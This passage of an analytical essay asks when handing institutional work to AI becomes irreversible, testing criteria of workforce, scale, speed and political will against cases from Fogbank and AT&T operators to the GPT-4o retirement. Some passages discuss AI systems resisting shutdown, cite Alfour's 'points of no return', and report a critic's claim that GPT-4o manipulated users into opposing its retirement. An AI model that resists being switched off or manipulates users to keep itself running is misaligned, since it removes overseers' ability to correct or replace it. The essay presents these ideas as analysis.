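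Fogbank refutes the version of the people criterion in which falling below the threshold makes recovery impossible, because NNSA recovered the function with almost no practitioners left. It supports a version in which the institution loses the ability to predict how long recovery will take. An institution with teachers can look up how long its last trainees took to qualify, but NNSA had to guess. It assumed that two years of test production would be enough, and it was still short of usable material seven years after the decision to restart.

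### How the Red List turns numbers into risk

Heritage Crafts, a British charity formerly called the Heritage Crafts Association, has tried to detect this kind of loss before it happens. It publishes a Red List of traditional crafts, modelled on the lists of endangered species. Bertram (2017), in *The Radcliffe Red List of Endangered Crafts*, calls a craft viable if it has enough craftspeople to pass the skills on to the next generation, so a craft can stop being viable well before its last practitioner is gone.

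The first edition used these categories:

| Category | Meaning | Rough number of practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Currently viable | Enough people to pass the craft on | Probably over 100 |
| Endangered | Enough people for now, but serious concerns about the future | No figure |
| Critically endangered | Serious risk that nobody will practise it | Probably under 5 |
| Extinct | Nobody has practised it since some point in the past generation | 0 |

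Bertram deliberately sets no fixed cut-offs, because crafts differ in how many people they need and the counts are uncertain. The researchers combine the number of practitioners and trainees with judgements about factors such as the market for the product. They also consider age, and in some crafts the youngest known practitioner was in their fifties or sixties. Benchpeg's *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions* also lists average age and opportunities to learn among the factors in the 2025 edition.

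That edition covers 285 crafts, of which 72 are critically endangered, 93 endangered and 115 viable, according to IHBC's *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published* (2025). The critically endangered group grew by ten in two years, but nine of the crafts in it were new to the list, so the increase is weak evidence of how fast crafts are declining. The list also relies on practitioners' self-reports, and its categories are informed judgements whose accuracy as forecasts is unknown.

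A craft can sometimes be revived after it has gone extinct. The Heritage Crafts Association's *The HCA Red List of Endangered Crafts* (2019) recorded that someone had revived sieve and riddle making, which the 2017 edition had listed as extinct. The 2019 edition also recorded the loss of mould and deckle making, which produces the frames for handmade paper, after its last practitioner died. Sieve making may have been easier to revive than Fogbank production because a sieve is simple enough for a newcomer to take apart and copy.

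An institution could adapt the method by recording how many people can do each task unaided, how old they are, how many can teach and how many are learning. It would also have to decide whether to count people it doesn't employ. An agency below its threshold might hire assessors from another agency or bring back retired staff, as the makers of the Stinger missile did. This works if other employers have kept their practitioners. If every agency delegates at about the same time, their recovery plans may all rely on the same few retirees. The Red List avoids this double counting because it covers a whole country.

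### How large the reserve has to be

The people criterion gives the number of people an institution needs at one moment. The institution would need more when an outage begins, because people keep leaving and forgetting skills while the trainees learn. Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, derive how many more.

They consider people who must detect errors when an automated checker is unavailable. Let *K* be the human capability that the organisation holds when the outage begins and *K\** the capability it needs throughout. A share *q* of capability survives each period, and training that starts when the outage begins first helps *L* periods later. After *j* periods without new training, the remaining capability is

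*q*^*j* × *K*

The organisation must therefore have *q*^*j* × *K* ≥ *K\** in every period from *j* = 0 to *j* = *L* − 1. The last of these periods is the hardest to cover, because capability has had the longest time to shrink. Dividing by *q*^(*L* − 1) gives the rule:

*K* ≥ *q*^−(*L* − 1) × *K\**

In Gan and Gan's example, the organisation needs a capability of 1, keeps 90% of its capability each period and waits four periods for new training to help. If it starts with 1, its capability falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 in the fourth period. To have 1 left by then, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372, because training that begins only when the outage starts would help too late.

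Training already under way reduces the reserve an organisation needs. In the same example, if training adds 0.1 of capability each period, it exactly replaces what the organisation loses, and a starting stock of 1 is enough. A steady intake of trainees can therefore substitute for a much larger starting headcount. The organisation also needs less in reserve if people regain skill by doing the work during the outage, or if the outage ends early.

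Gan and Gan measure capability by how well people detect errors, but the same arithmetic applies roughly to staff numbers. If 10% of staff leave each year and training takes 18 months, a month-by-month calculation shows that the agency needs about 435 practitioners at the start of an outage to have 375 in the last month before the recruits qualify. If it also wants 25 people teaching throughout, it needs about 464. It has 400, which is too few in either case, although claimants' willingness to wait up to eight weeks would cover part of the gap.

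### Why a better AI can leave a weaker reserve

It would be natural to blame a missing reserve on careless managers. Gan and Gan show that a careful organisation could end up without one. In their simulation, an organisation uses an automated checker that is unavailable 20% of the time, in rare but long outages. Each period it chooses how much to spend on human practice and training so as to minimise its total expected cost, including all the harm from missed errors. The only difference between the three cases is how good the checker is:

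| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected with checker | At start of outage | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

A better checker leaves fewer errors for people to find, so extra human skill helps less while the checker works, and the organisation cuts practice. When a checker fails after working for a long time, users of the best checker detect 21.5% of errors, close to the 12.6% that people with no training in the task would detect, while users of the worst checker detect 75.0%. The gap between the two groups of users shrinks to about six points within ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding skills at once and, in this model, new training helps from the next period. With a training lag like the agency's,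 the gap would last longer.

The best checker is still the better choice on average, since over a long history its users miss 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for users of the worst. But during outages its users miss far more (41.3% against 23.0%). Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors cause. A few months of undetected coding errors may be tolerable if engineers can fix them later, but a few months of missed cancers would not be.

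Gan and Gan chose the simulation's numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the 53-point gap does not estimate the effect in any real workplace. The result also holds only if people and the checker are substitutes. If a better tool instead made expert interpretation more valuable, the organisation might invest more in its experts. Where the mechanism operates, however, any test based on staff numbers is unreliable, because a weakened organisation could still employ the same people as before.

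The simulation also suggests that a reserve need not be very expensive. If the organisation with the best checker is required to maintain the ability to detect at least half of all errors in an outage, its costs rise by about 15%. It could detect about the same share at the start of an outage, with no extra skill, by letting people wrongly flag 20% of sound cases instead of 5%. An organisation that bears only part of the harm has less reason to do either. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when an outage begins, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

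### Regrowing the agency's workforce

The number of practitioners can multiply if some of them teach. If half of the agency's 400 practitioners teach three trainees each, 600 new assessors qualify after 18 months, bringing the total to 1,000. If half of those teach in turn, and the pattern continues, the agency has 2,500 practitioners after three years and 6,250 after four and a half, ignoring departures. Assessing all 3 million claims at two hours each takes 3,750 people, so the third cohort provides more than enough to complete the handback. Losing 10% of practitioners a year would lower the total after the third cohort only a little, to about 5,200.

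By the same arithmetic, 16 practitioners would be enough for the ministers' ten-year plan to reach 3,750 within nine years. If 10% left each year, it would take 23. During a planned handback the AI still does the work, so *S* is zero and the people criterion is very hard to fail. The AI might also help with the teaching.

This fast growth depends on two generous assumptions. One is that people can teach as soon as they qualify. The other is that half the staff are free to teach, which is untrue after a sudden loss. If 200 people taught, the other 200 could decide only 160,000 of the year's 300,000 urgent claims. The agency could protect those claimants by keeping 375 people on urgent work and letting only the rest teach. The table changes one assumption at a time and again ignores departures:

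| Time since start | Half of all practitioners teach | New assessors work 18 months before they can teach | 375 stay on urgent claims and the rest teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 18 months | 1,000 | 1,000 | 475 |
| 3 years | 2,500 | 1,600 | 775 |
| 4.5 years | 6,250 | 3,100 | 1,975 |
| 6 years | Complete | 5,500 | 6,775 |

Either change delays full recovery from four and a half years to six. The recovery in the last column is also the most fragile, because its first cohort adds only 75 people, and at 10% a year about 58 of the original 400 would leave before that cohort qualified. The workforce would stop growing if people left at a slightly higher rate or if a few teachers were called back to clear a queue.

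All these schedules aim at 3,750 practitioners, which is enough only if claims stay at 3 million a year.

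## When the work has outgrown any human workforce

Claims may not stay at that level. When a decision costs almost nothing, an agency can accept more applications and reassess existing recipients more often, and each extra claim raises the number of people it would need to take the work back. Another definition of irreversibility therefore measures the work instead of the workers. The number of staff that a function needs is

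*H* = *V* × *h* / *w*

where *V* is the number of cases a year, *h* is the hours per case and *w* is the hours that each practitioner works in a year. The institution has lost the function when

*H* > *W*

where *W* is the largest number of practitioners it could assemble within the time and cost allowed.

The formula gives 1,250 assessors for the invented agency's old service and 3,750 for today's claims (3,000,000 × 2 / 1,600). Even if all 1,250 original assessors had stayed and kept in practice, they could decide only a third of the claims. Preserving skills would not have prevented this shortage, which is the main argument for a separate criterion.

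Whether 3,750 is too many depends on *W*. A national government could probably find that many people, so the agency fails the test only if *W* means the staff its present budget would pay for. "Any human workforce" is much harder to outgrow. Even to need a million assessors, the agency would have to receive 800 million claims a year, more than 250 times its present load. Most institutions would probably run out of money for staff long before they ran out of people to hire.

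Whether human assessors can catch up can depend more on how fast claims grow than on how many there are. In the fastest training schedule above, the workforce multiplies by 2.5 every 18 months, or grows by about 84% a year. If claims grew by 10% a year, the agency would receive 7.8 million after ten years and need about 9,700 assessors, and its trainees would still catch up. They would never catch up if claims doubled every year, because claims would then grow faster than the workforce.

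### Volume and speed

More staff can handle a higher volume because they work in parallel, but they cannot make any single decision faster. Suppose that a bank has two seconds to approve a card payment and a fraud analyst needs two minutes to judge one. A thousand analysts could judge 30,000 payments an hour, and every judgement would come 118 seconds too late. People can take over such work only if

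*r* ≤ *d*

where *r* is the shortest time in which a competent person can decide and *d* is the time within which the decision is still useful. The number of staff does not appear in this condition.

People can also be too slow even when no single decision is urgent. If an AI system makes 200 changes to a program, each building on the last, and each has to wait an hour for a reviewer, the job takes at least 200 hours. Hiring more reviewers would let a firm run more such jobs at once, but it wouldn't shorten any of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a safety assessment of one of the company's models, lists a similar risk for society as a whole, that AI progress could be so fast that it "challenges the response time of human oversight and governance".

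Some deadlines can be moved. The bank could let small payments through and investigate them afterwards, accepting some fraud, or make customers wait for large ones. It can't do either when an opponent sets the pace, as in an automated attack on its computers. So the speed condition is the stricter of the two, but an analyst applying it has to check who set the deadline and whether they could move it.

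### The telephone exchanges

About a century ago, AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, feared that it would run out of people to work as operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up more than half of its workforce. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses company archives and census records to study why AT&T replaced its operators and why the change took so long.

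The work grew faster than the number of customers. The number of possible connections rises roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so a city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. In a large city, one operator usually took the caller's request and passed it to a second, who rang the destination, and sometimes a third operator worked between them. Operators also had to learn more exchange names and reach more positions on the switchboard. In the staffing formula, *h* rose with *V*.

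Telephone operators were fast enough. An operator taking requests could connect 200 to 300 calls an hour at peak times, and the second operator could complete 800 to 1,000. An inventor outside AT&T had built a mechanical switch in 1889, but machines did not match people on connection times and errors until the late 1910s. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and retired its last manual exchange in 1978.

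Part of the work went to the customers. Bell managers had objected to automatic systems because callers would have to dial for themselves, according to the Richmond Fed. An institution that takes work back from a machine can also shift some of it to the people it serves, for example by asking claimants to calculate their own income. This lowers *h* for the staff, but the claimants spend the time instead.

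### Would every woman have had to become an operator?

In a May 1930 memo that Feigenbaum and Gross quote, an AT&T official warned that if growth continued, the company would need most of the young women in American cities within a few years. A much stronger version still circulates in a passage that the Japanese web page *2 労働力ニーズ* quotes and credits to the management writer Peter Drucker. According to that passage, a Bell statistician projected in about 1909 that every American woman between 17 and 60 would have to work a switchboard by 1925 or 1930, and Bell engineers put the first automatic switchboard into service two years after the projection.

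The story's dates are wrong, since Infostory's *This Day In Information* (2011) places the first automatic switchboard in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. Infostory also gives a milder version in which AT&T, to win over customers who disliked dialling, predicted a shortage of suitable young women. If so, the company had a reason to exaggerate the shortage.

Figures from Feigenbaum and Gross allow a rough check of the claim. The telephone industry employed nearly 190,000 operators in 1930, when 32% of Bell telephones were on dial. If those operators served only the other 68%, a fully manual network would have needed about 280,000. The true figure might have been higher, because dial came first to the big cities, where manual work was hardest. But even three times as many operators would be 840,000, and the country had more than 30 million women of the ages in the story. Using the original estimate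 of 280,000, the claim is wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

Other evidence supports this. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that operators never made up more than about 4% of young, white, American-born working women. The country also found far more operators later. In 1950, the Bell System had over 342,000, and private switchboards in offices, hotels and apartment buildings had another million, according to SPARK Museum's *A Nation United by Telephone*.

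The 1930 memo is more defensible because it concerned a much smaller group. But it depended on continued growth, and the industry handled fewer calls in 1932 than in 1927. AT&T had also narrowed *W* by hiring only women who met specific demographic and behavioural criteria. Feigenbaum and Gross think a broader pool would eventually have reached the same limit. Even so, AT&T was running short of people it was willing to hire at the wages it was willing to pay, not of people who could do the work.

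### Code and conference papers

AI-written code is growing much faster than telephone traffic did. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news article on the amended filing, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. It also reports that the daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average, roughly a sixfold increase each year. A training scheme that multiplies its staff by 1.84 a year could not keep up with that growth.

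With this figure, the staffing formula implies that Anthropic would need 45 engineers for each one it has now to write the same amount of code at the 2024 pace. It would probably not need that much code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, while the median answer in a poll of 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much output. The poll answers are self-estimates, but they suggest that lines of code overstate the useful work that people would have to replace. The jump from eight to 45 in one quarter may also partly reflect a different way of counting.

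Google's figures give more detail about the remaining human role. As of April, AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reported in October that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind's staff can therefore still direct the volume of code being produced, but they may no longer be able to write it all themselves, because an engineer can steer in minutes a change that would take days to write.

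Checking is the part that people still do, so the strain shows there first. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, calls reviewing the next bottleneck in software. Scientific conferences publish better figures for this than software firms do. Gan and Gan tabulate the number of papers for each area chair at ICLR and at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. The last column here applies the staffing formula to their counts:

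| Conference | Submissions | Area chairs | Submissions per area chair | Area chairs needed to keep the 2024 load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 7,262 | 624 | 11.6 | 624 |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 823 | 14.1 | 997 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 15,671 | 1,393 | 11.2 | 1,393 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 1,663 | 13.0 | 1,918 |

ICLR was 174 area chairs short of its old ratio, and NeurIPS was 255 short. Both conferences could conceivably have recruited that many, so the shortages are signs of strain, not evidence that the work had outgrown the available workforce. Gan and Gan do not attribute the rise to AI, since machine learning was growing anyway.

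The link to AI is clearer at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions* (2026), had 1,665 papers in November, up from about 800 at the two previous editions. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

### Sending the extra work away

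That explanation is also the best objection to the scale criterion. If much of the new volume exists only because AI made it easy to produce, an institution that loses its AI can stop producing it. STOC has already begun to ration submissions by limiting each author to five, making submissions public under the authors' names, and requiring a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions still doubled, though they might have risen further without the rules. Software firms could ration too, and some of what they stopped producing might be no loss. *AI is helping coders save time* (Hale, 2026) links faster coding to more low-quality output, or "slop", and a heavier burden on reviewers.

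How easily the agency could return to its old volume depends largely on where the extra 2 million claims came from. If it used to reassess recipients every three years and began doing so annually because the AI made it cheap, it could return to the old timetable, and most recipients would be glad. But if the extra claims come from people who were always entitled and had never managed to complete the old form, returning to the old volume would mean turning them away.

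Rationing is not the only way to reduce the work. The agency could also use triage, which means sorting cases and giving the most attention to those that need it most. These options assume the same 1,600 working hours a year:

| Response | Claims decided in a year | Hours per claim | Assessors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | 3 million | 2 | 3,750 |
| Simpler rules | 3 million | 1 | 1,875 |
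| Triage | 1 million in full, 2 million by a quick check | 2 or 0.25 | About 1,560 |
| Old volume | 1 million | 2 | 1,250 |
| Urgent claims only | 300,000 | 2 | 375 |

With 400 practitioners, the agency could manage only the last option immediately. But simpler rules, triage or a return to the old volume would each cut the target for a planned handback by at least half. If half the practitioners taught, the agency would reach any of these targets within three years instead of four and a half. If 375 had to stay on urgent claims, it would take four and a half years instead of six.

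These options lower the quality of the service in different ways. A 15-minute check will miss things that a two-hour assessment would catch, unless the assessor refers more doubtful cases for a full assessment. Gan and Gan model a similar tradeoff. To catch 90% of errors without the automated checker, reviewers who may wrongly flag 20% of sound cases need about half as much task-specific capability as reviewers who may flag only 5%. Each wrongly flagged case must then be checked again or delayed, which takes up some of the time saved.

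Gan and Gan also note that an organisation able to postpone a decision safely, or suspend the service, may need few or no human reserves. A conference can skip a year, and a benefits agency can postpone a routine reassessment but not a first payment to somebody with no money. The scale criterion should therefore count only the cases that the institution would still have to decide, so that *V* depends on the minimum service level rather than the AI's current caseload.

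### When others have built on the new volume

Rationing works less well once other systems rely on the larger or faster service. For example, to introduce telephone dialling, AT&T had to change handsets, directories, billing, accounting and exchange buildings, and devise a numbering system that turned exchange names into digits. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the slow pace of automation to these connections. After the change, the same connections would have made it hard to go back.

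In Feigenbaum and Gross's model of the firm, each activity combines its own task with one central task, such as switching calls. Let *a* be the saving per activity from mechanising the central task, and *b* the saving from doing both tasks by the same method, either by hand or by machine. In a fully manual firm, mechanising only the central task saves *a* − *b*, which is a loss if *b* is larger. Feigenbaum and Gross consider only adoption, but their equations also apply to reversal. In a fully mechanised firm, returning only the central task to people costs *a* + *b*.

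With *a* = 10 and *b* = 15, mechanising switching alone would cost the firm 5 per activity, and handing only switching back to people would cost 25. Returning every task to people would cost 20, because the methods would match again. Undoing everything would therefore be cheaper than undoing one part, even before counting the price of new equipment. Most institutions don't control everything that connects to their work, so they may only be able to undo one part, at the higher cost.

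Competition can create a similar dependence on speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that the laboratory's chief gave AI's help in building its successors as a major reason for the laboratory's recent gains, and connects that help with a faster release schedule. Either company could return to its 2024 volume of code, since people were writing most of it then, but a company that did so alone would expect to fall behind. Anthropic was addressing investors, however, and had a reason to present automation as essential to its business.

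An institution may also lose its own AI while everyone else keeps theirs. STOC lets both authors and reviewers use AI. If the reviewers had to stop, authors could keep submitting at the new rate, and only a stricter limit on submissions would protect the reviewers. The agency would face the same problem if claimants used AI to complete their forms and write appeals. It would have to decide 3 million claims by hand or persuade ministers to restrict who may apply, over the objections of people who had come to expect same-day decisions.

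## When reversal costs more than politics will bear

Ministers could avoid those objections by hiring enough assessors to decide every claim, if they were willing to pay for them. The political criterion makes that willingness the test. A function is lost when people could still take it back, but those who would have to approve the reversal will not accept what it costs:

*X* > *C*

where *X* is the cost of reversal and *C* is the highest cost that the decision-makers would accept. In the general form, *C* was the cost allowed, and anyone could set it. Here governments, company boards and voters set it, and they count more than money. A minister may worry less about the wage bill than about slower payments in an election year.

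The argument for this definition is that the ability to reverse a handover protects people only if someone is willing to use it. An agency could keep thousands of trained assessors and excellent manuals, but if no minister will ever order a return to human assessment, its claimants are no better off than if the assessors had left. The scale criterion also depends on willingness to pay, as the staffing limits at AT&T and the benefits agency showed.

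A difficulty with this definition is that people may refuse to pay for reversal because they prefer the machine. Hardly anyone would pay to bring back lift operators or regard their disappearance as a loss of control.

### Systems that people will not want to switch off

Gabriel Alfour, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes two points of no return. The "hard" point comes when AI systems are capable enough to stop people from turning them off. The "soft" point comes when people no longer want to turn them off, for instance because the systems are too entangled with the economy, the armed forces, geopolitics or people's romantic relationships. He thinks the soft point is underrated, roughly as irrecoverable as the hard one, and quite likely to come first.

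That order is plausible because a system only has to be useful or loved for people to defend it, while it would need extraordinary abilities to resist a determined government. Kokotajlo's example, in which narrow AI systems earn too much money for anyone to restrain them, is a soft point of no return in this sense.

One reader objected that political will comes and goes. A government unwilling to confront AI companies this year might become willing after a disaster and unwilling again later, so "no return" seems the wrong name for a lack of political will. The reader could imagine mass unemployment leading voters to elect opponents of AI, though four years between elections is a long time given how fast AI is advancing.

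Alfour replied that he had meant something more permanent than a lack of interest in regulation: a society can become so captive to AI that it has hardly any independent will to govern left. This answers the objection, but it shifts the claim from what people want to whether their institutions can still act on their own judgement. A scandal can change what people want within a week, but it does much less to restore independent judgement in a ministry that gets all its advice about an AI system from the company that sells it.

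The stronger claim is also harder to establish. Alfour believes that a single G20 country could once have made banning superintelligent AI a priority, and that it is now close to inconceivable for a country to act alone and lead others. The reader found it quite conceivable, and neither had a way to measure it. Political scientists have at least studied how the will to reverse narrower decisions disappears.

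### How a policy acquires defenders

Governments often cannot withdraw a pension or a subsidy once they have introduced it. Political scientists explain this by *policy feedback*, in which a policy changes the interests and resources of the groups that later defend or attack it. Pierson (1993) reviewed the research in *When Effect Becomes Cause* and distinguished several mechanisms, which can build on one another.

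A policy creates people with something to lose. After the United States made its pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organised and demanded further improvements. A policy can also make organising easier. Where trade unions ran the unemployment funds, as in Sweden, workers had a practical reason to join a union, and membership rose quickly and stayed high. A group can also gain influence over later decisions when a government comes to depend on it for information or skilled staff. An AI supplier would have this influence over a benefits agency if the supplier's engineers were the only people who understood how the system decided claims.

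Meanwhile, other people adapt their lives. American housing and transport policies after the Second World War encouraged families to settle in suburbs, and those suburbs later limited what politicians could do about energy use and school segregation. Pierson borrows four conditions that favour this kind of lock-in from the economist Brian Arthur: high set-up costs, improvement with practice, advantages from doing what others do, and self-fulfilling expectations. The agency could easily meet all of them. It has paid to connect its records to the AI, and its managers have learned to run it. Landlords and charities rely on same-day decisions. Young people see no future in becoming assessors, so few apply, which makes the AI harder to replace.

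By this stage, voters may punish a government that takes the service away. In his 1994 book on the Reagan and Thatcher governments, Pierson argued that beneficiaries notice the loss when a government cuts a welfare programme, while each taxpayer gains too little to care. Governments that wanted cuts therefore tried to hide or postpone the losses, impose them on only some beneficiaries, or compensate the people best able to resist.

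American Social Security was especially hard to change. Today's workers pay for today's pensioners, so a move to private savings would make one generation pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. Pierson partly attributes Reagan's failure to restructure public pensions to this "double-payment problem". Thatcher managed a major shift towards private pensions in Britain, where governments of alternating parties had never let an earnings-related state scheme mature. If the comparison applies to AI, a delegation's age matters as well as its size, because people have had less time to make arrangements that depend on a recent one.

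Pierson cautioned that researchers could easily find persuasive examples of these effects but did not know how common they were or when to expect them. He also pointed out that lock-in tends to remove an issue from politics, because nobody campaigns for an alternative that looks implausible, and researchers then have no conflict to observe. If nobody has asked the benefits agency for a human decision in years, its claimants may be content with the AI, or they may have stopped thinking of human assessors as a possibility.

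### How a policy loses them

Feedback can also weaken a policy in democracies, as the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described in 2015. A policy may impose unexpected losses on groups that are already organised. Politicians who want change can draw attention to those losses, since voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. New alternatives may also appear after the policy begins.

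An AI system that wrongly refused thousands of disabled claimants would set off the first of these processes, because disability charities already know how to campaign. Simpler benefit rules or a faster way of training assessors would be new alternatives. Voters' dislike of losses can make the system harder to remove while they fear losing same-day decisions, but easier to remove once they know someone who has lost a payment.

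Eric Patashnik's 2008 book *Reforms at Risk* asked why some reforms survive after the politicians who passed them have moved on. Airline deregulation in the United States lasted partly because airlines built new route networks around it and Congress abolished the board that had regulated fares. The 1986 tax reform removed many tax breaks, but the groups that wanted them remained, and Congress gradually granted new ones. Galvin and Thurston, in *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, similarly conclude from later research that a policy becomes hard to reverse if important groups invest in it and former opponents come to support it, but that neither happens automatically. Patashnik, in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, adds that a policy sometimes creates its own opposition.

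On this account, delegation to AI may or may not remove the interests that supported the old arrangement. Closing an agency's training school and dismissing its assessors is similar to abolishing the fares board, but those interests remain if the agency still employs unionized assessors who resent the change.

### Cities that took work back

American local governments have contracted out work on a large scale, and they often take it back. Warner and Hefetz (2012) found in *Insourcing and Outsourcing*, using survey data on 67 services, that from 2002 to 2007 these governments brought services in-house roughly as often as they newly contracted them out. City managers seem to have been experimenting. They returned services to public employees when contracts saved too little money or were hard to monitor.

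*Results of ICMA's 2017 Alternative Service Delivery Survey* (Warner and Aldag, 2018) gives more recent figures for American cities and counties. Of 2,296 governments, 14% had brought contracted services back in-house, down from 18% in 2012. Of those that answered a question about contributing factors, 54% named unsatisfactory quality, 46% insufficient savings, and only 21% strong political support for the change. In *Pragmatic Municipalism*, Warner (2024) likewise attributes the American reversals mainly to practical concerns about cost and quality.

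This is fairly good evidence against the idea that delegation creates permanent defenders. Contractors have money and an interest in keeping the work, but hundreds of local governments took it back anyway, mostly without a political campaign. We can't work out the odds for any particular contract from these figures, because a government that took back one small service counts the same as one that took back ten.

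AI would also remove some of the reasons for these reversals. In 22% of cases, the government's own staff had made a successful proposal to do the work, and an agency without practitioners has nobody to write one. Larger governments with more capacity to deliver services are more likely to report reversals, while fiscal stress makes no measurable difference. Willingness to take work back may therefore depend on still being able to do it. Warner and Hefetz recommend keeping some capacity in-house for this reason, and note that dividing a service between public staff and contractors preserves an alternative if the contracts fail.

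Employees can also resist a delegation before it happens. Among governments that reported obstacles to private delivery, 46% cited opposition from their own line employees, the most common obstacle. Once those employees have left, the people who would gain most from a reversal are assessors the agency has not yet hired, who have no union to press for it.

Local governments have also been checking their contracts less. Warner and Aldag report that 47% evaluated their private contracts in 2002 and only 25% in 2017. A government that doesn't evaluate its contracts is unlikely to discover that quality has fallen, so reversals due to poor quality could become rarer even if contractors get worse.

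### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

AI companies sometimes withdraw systems that their users want to keep. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT the same day. Users protested in a public question session with Sam Altman, its chief executive. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

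These users had adapted to the model much as Pierson's beneficiaries adapt to a policy. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts from the protest, describes people who had built the model into their daily work and others who felt close to it. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment, and 6% expressed both attachment and practical dependence. Many paying customers also objected on principle to losing the choice.

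Supporters of GPT-4o won a delay of six months. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when, by its account, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign to save the model, says that by October 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep it and about thirty had held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters. The campaigners' demands shrank from bringing the model back, to publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), to a promise not to delete it. OpenAI did not respond. Under its retirement schedule, developers are due to lose access to the remaining standard versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027.

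OpenAI's actions resemble the tactics in Pierson's book, whether or not it planned them that way. The company restored the model only for paying customers, made its newer models warmer, and waited until most people had moved to them. Campaigners disputed the 0.1% figure, arguing that free users could not select GPT-4o and that ChatGPT kept switching others to GPT-5. If they were right, the figure partly reflected how hard the model was to reach and understated how many people wanted it.

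The model may have produced its supporters' feelings. A critic named Terre argued, VentureBeat reports, that GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people's preferences that it shaped their behaviour in ways that led them to resist its retirement. This would be a small version of what Alfour fears, since the wish to keep the system would come partly from the system. Terre's argument could also be unfair to people who simply found the tool useful, and the share of posts about practical work suggests that some did.

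OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o despite the objections of users who were attached to it. Few people used the model by the end, they had no vote in the decision, and OpenAI could offer them another AI. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that the same complaints returned in November 2026, when the company announced that model's retirement date. GPT-4o is good evidence that a supplier can withdraw a model from people who are attached to it. It is much weaker evidence about whether work can be returned to people, because that would have left users with no AI at all.

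### Political money and voters in 2026

AI companies and their investors have far more money than ChatGPT's users to spend on politics. In the 2026 American midterm elections, they spent much of it through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the committees backed by OpenAI's leaders and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them.

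Their network, Leading the Future, started with about $100 million. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had co-authored New York's AI safety law. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat may not have been a punishment for his position on it.

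The industry then became more cautious. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers attributed this to the public's growing hostility to AI. In the South Carolina Senate race, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a candidate whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. Stan also reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day.

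The first stages of policy feedback are clearly under way, since an industry that profits from AI has organised to protect it. The results give less support to the claim that the industry can punish its opponents. They fit another pattern that Pierson describes, in which a policy provokes its opponents to organise. American businesses organised in this way in the 1970s, when new regulations affected many industries at once, and AI now affects many occupations and towns at once. But many things influence elections, and none of these votes was about whether people should take a function back from AI, since a town that rejects a data centre can still use AI that runs elsewhere.

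Schools have come closer to actually withdrawing AI. In September 2026, the two largest American school districts announced limits on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported that month. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Both districts acted after the technology was in wide use, so wide use alone does not make a restriction politically impossible.

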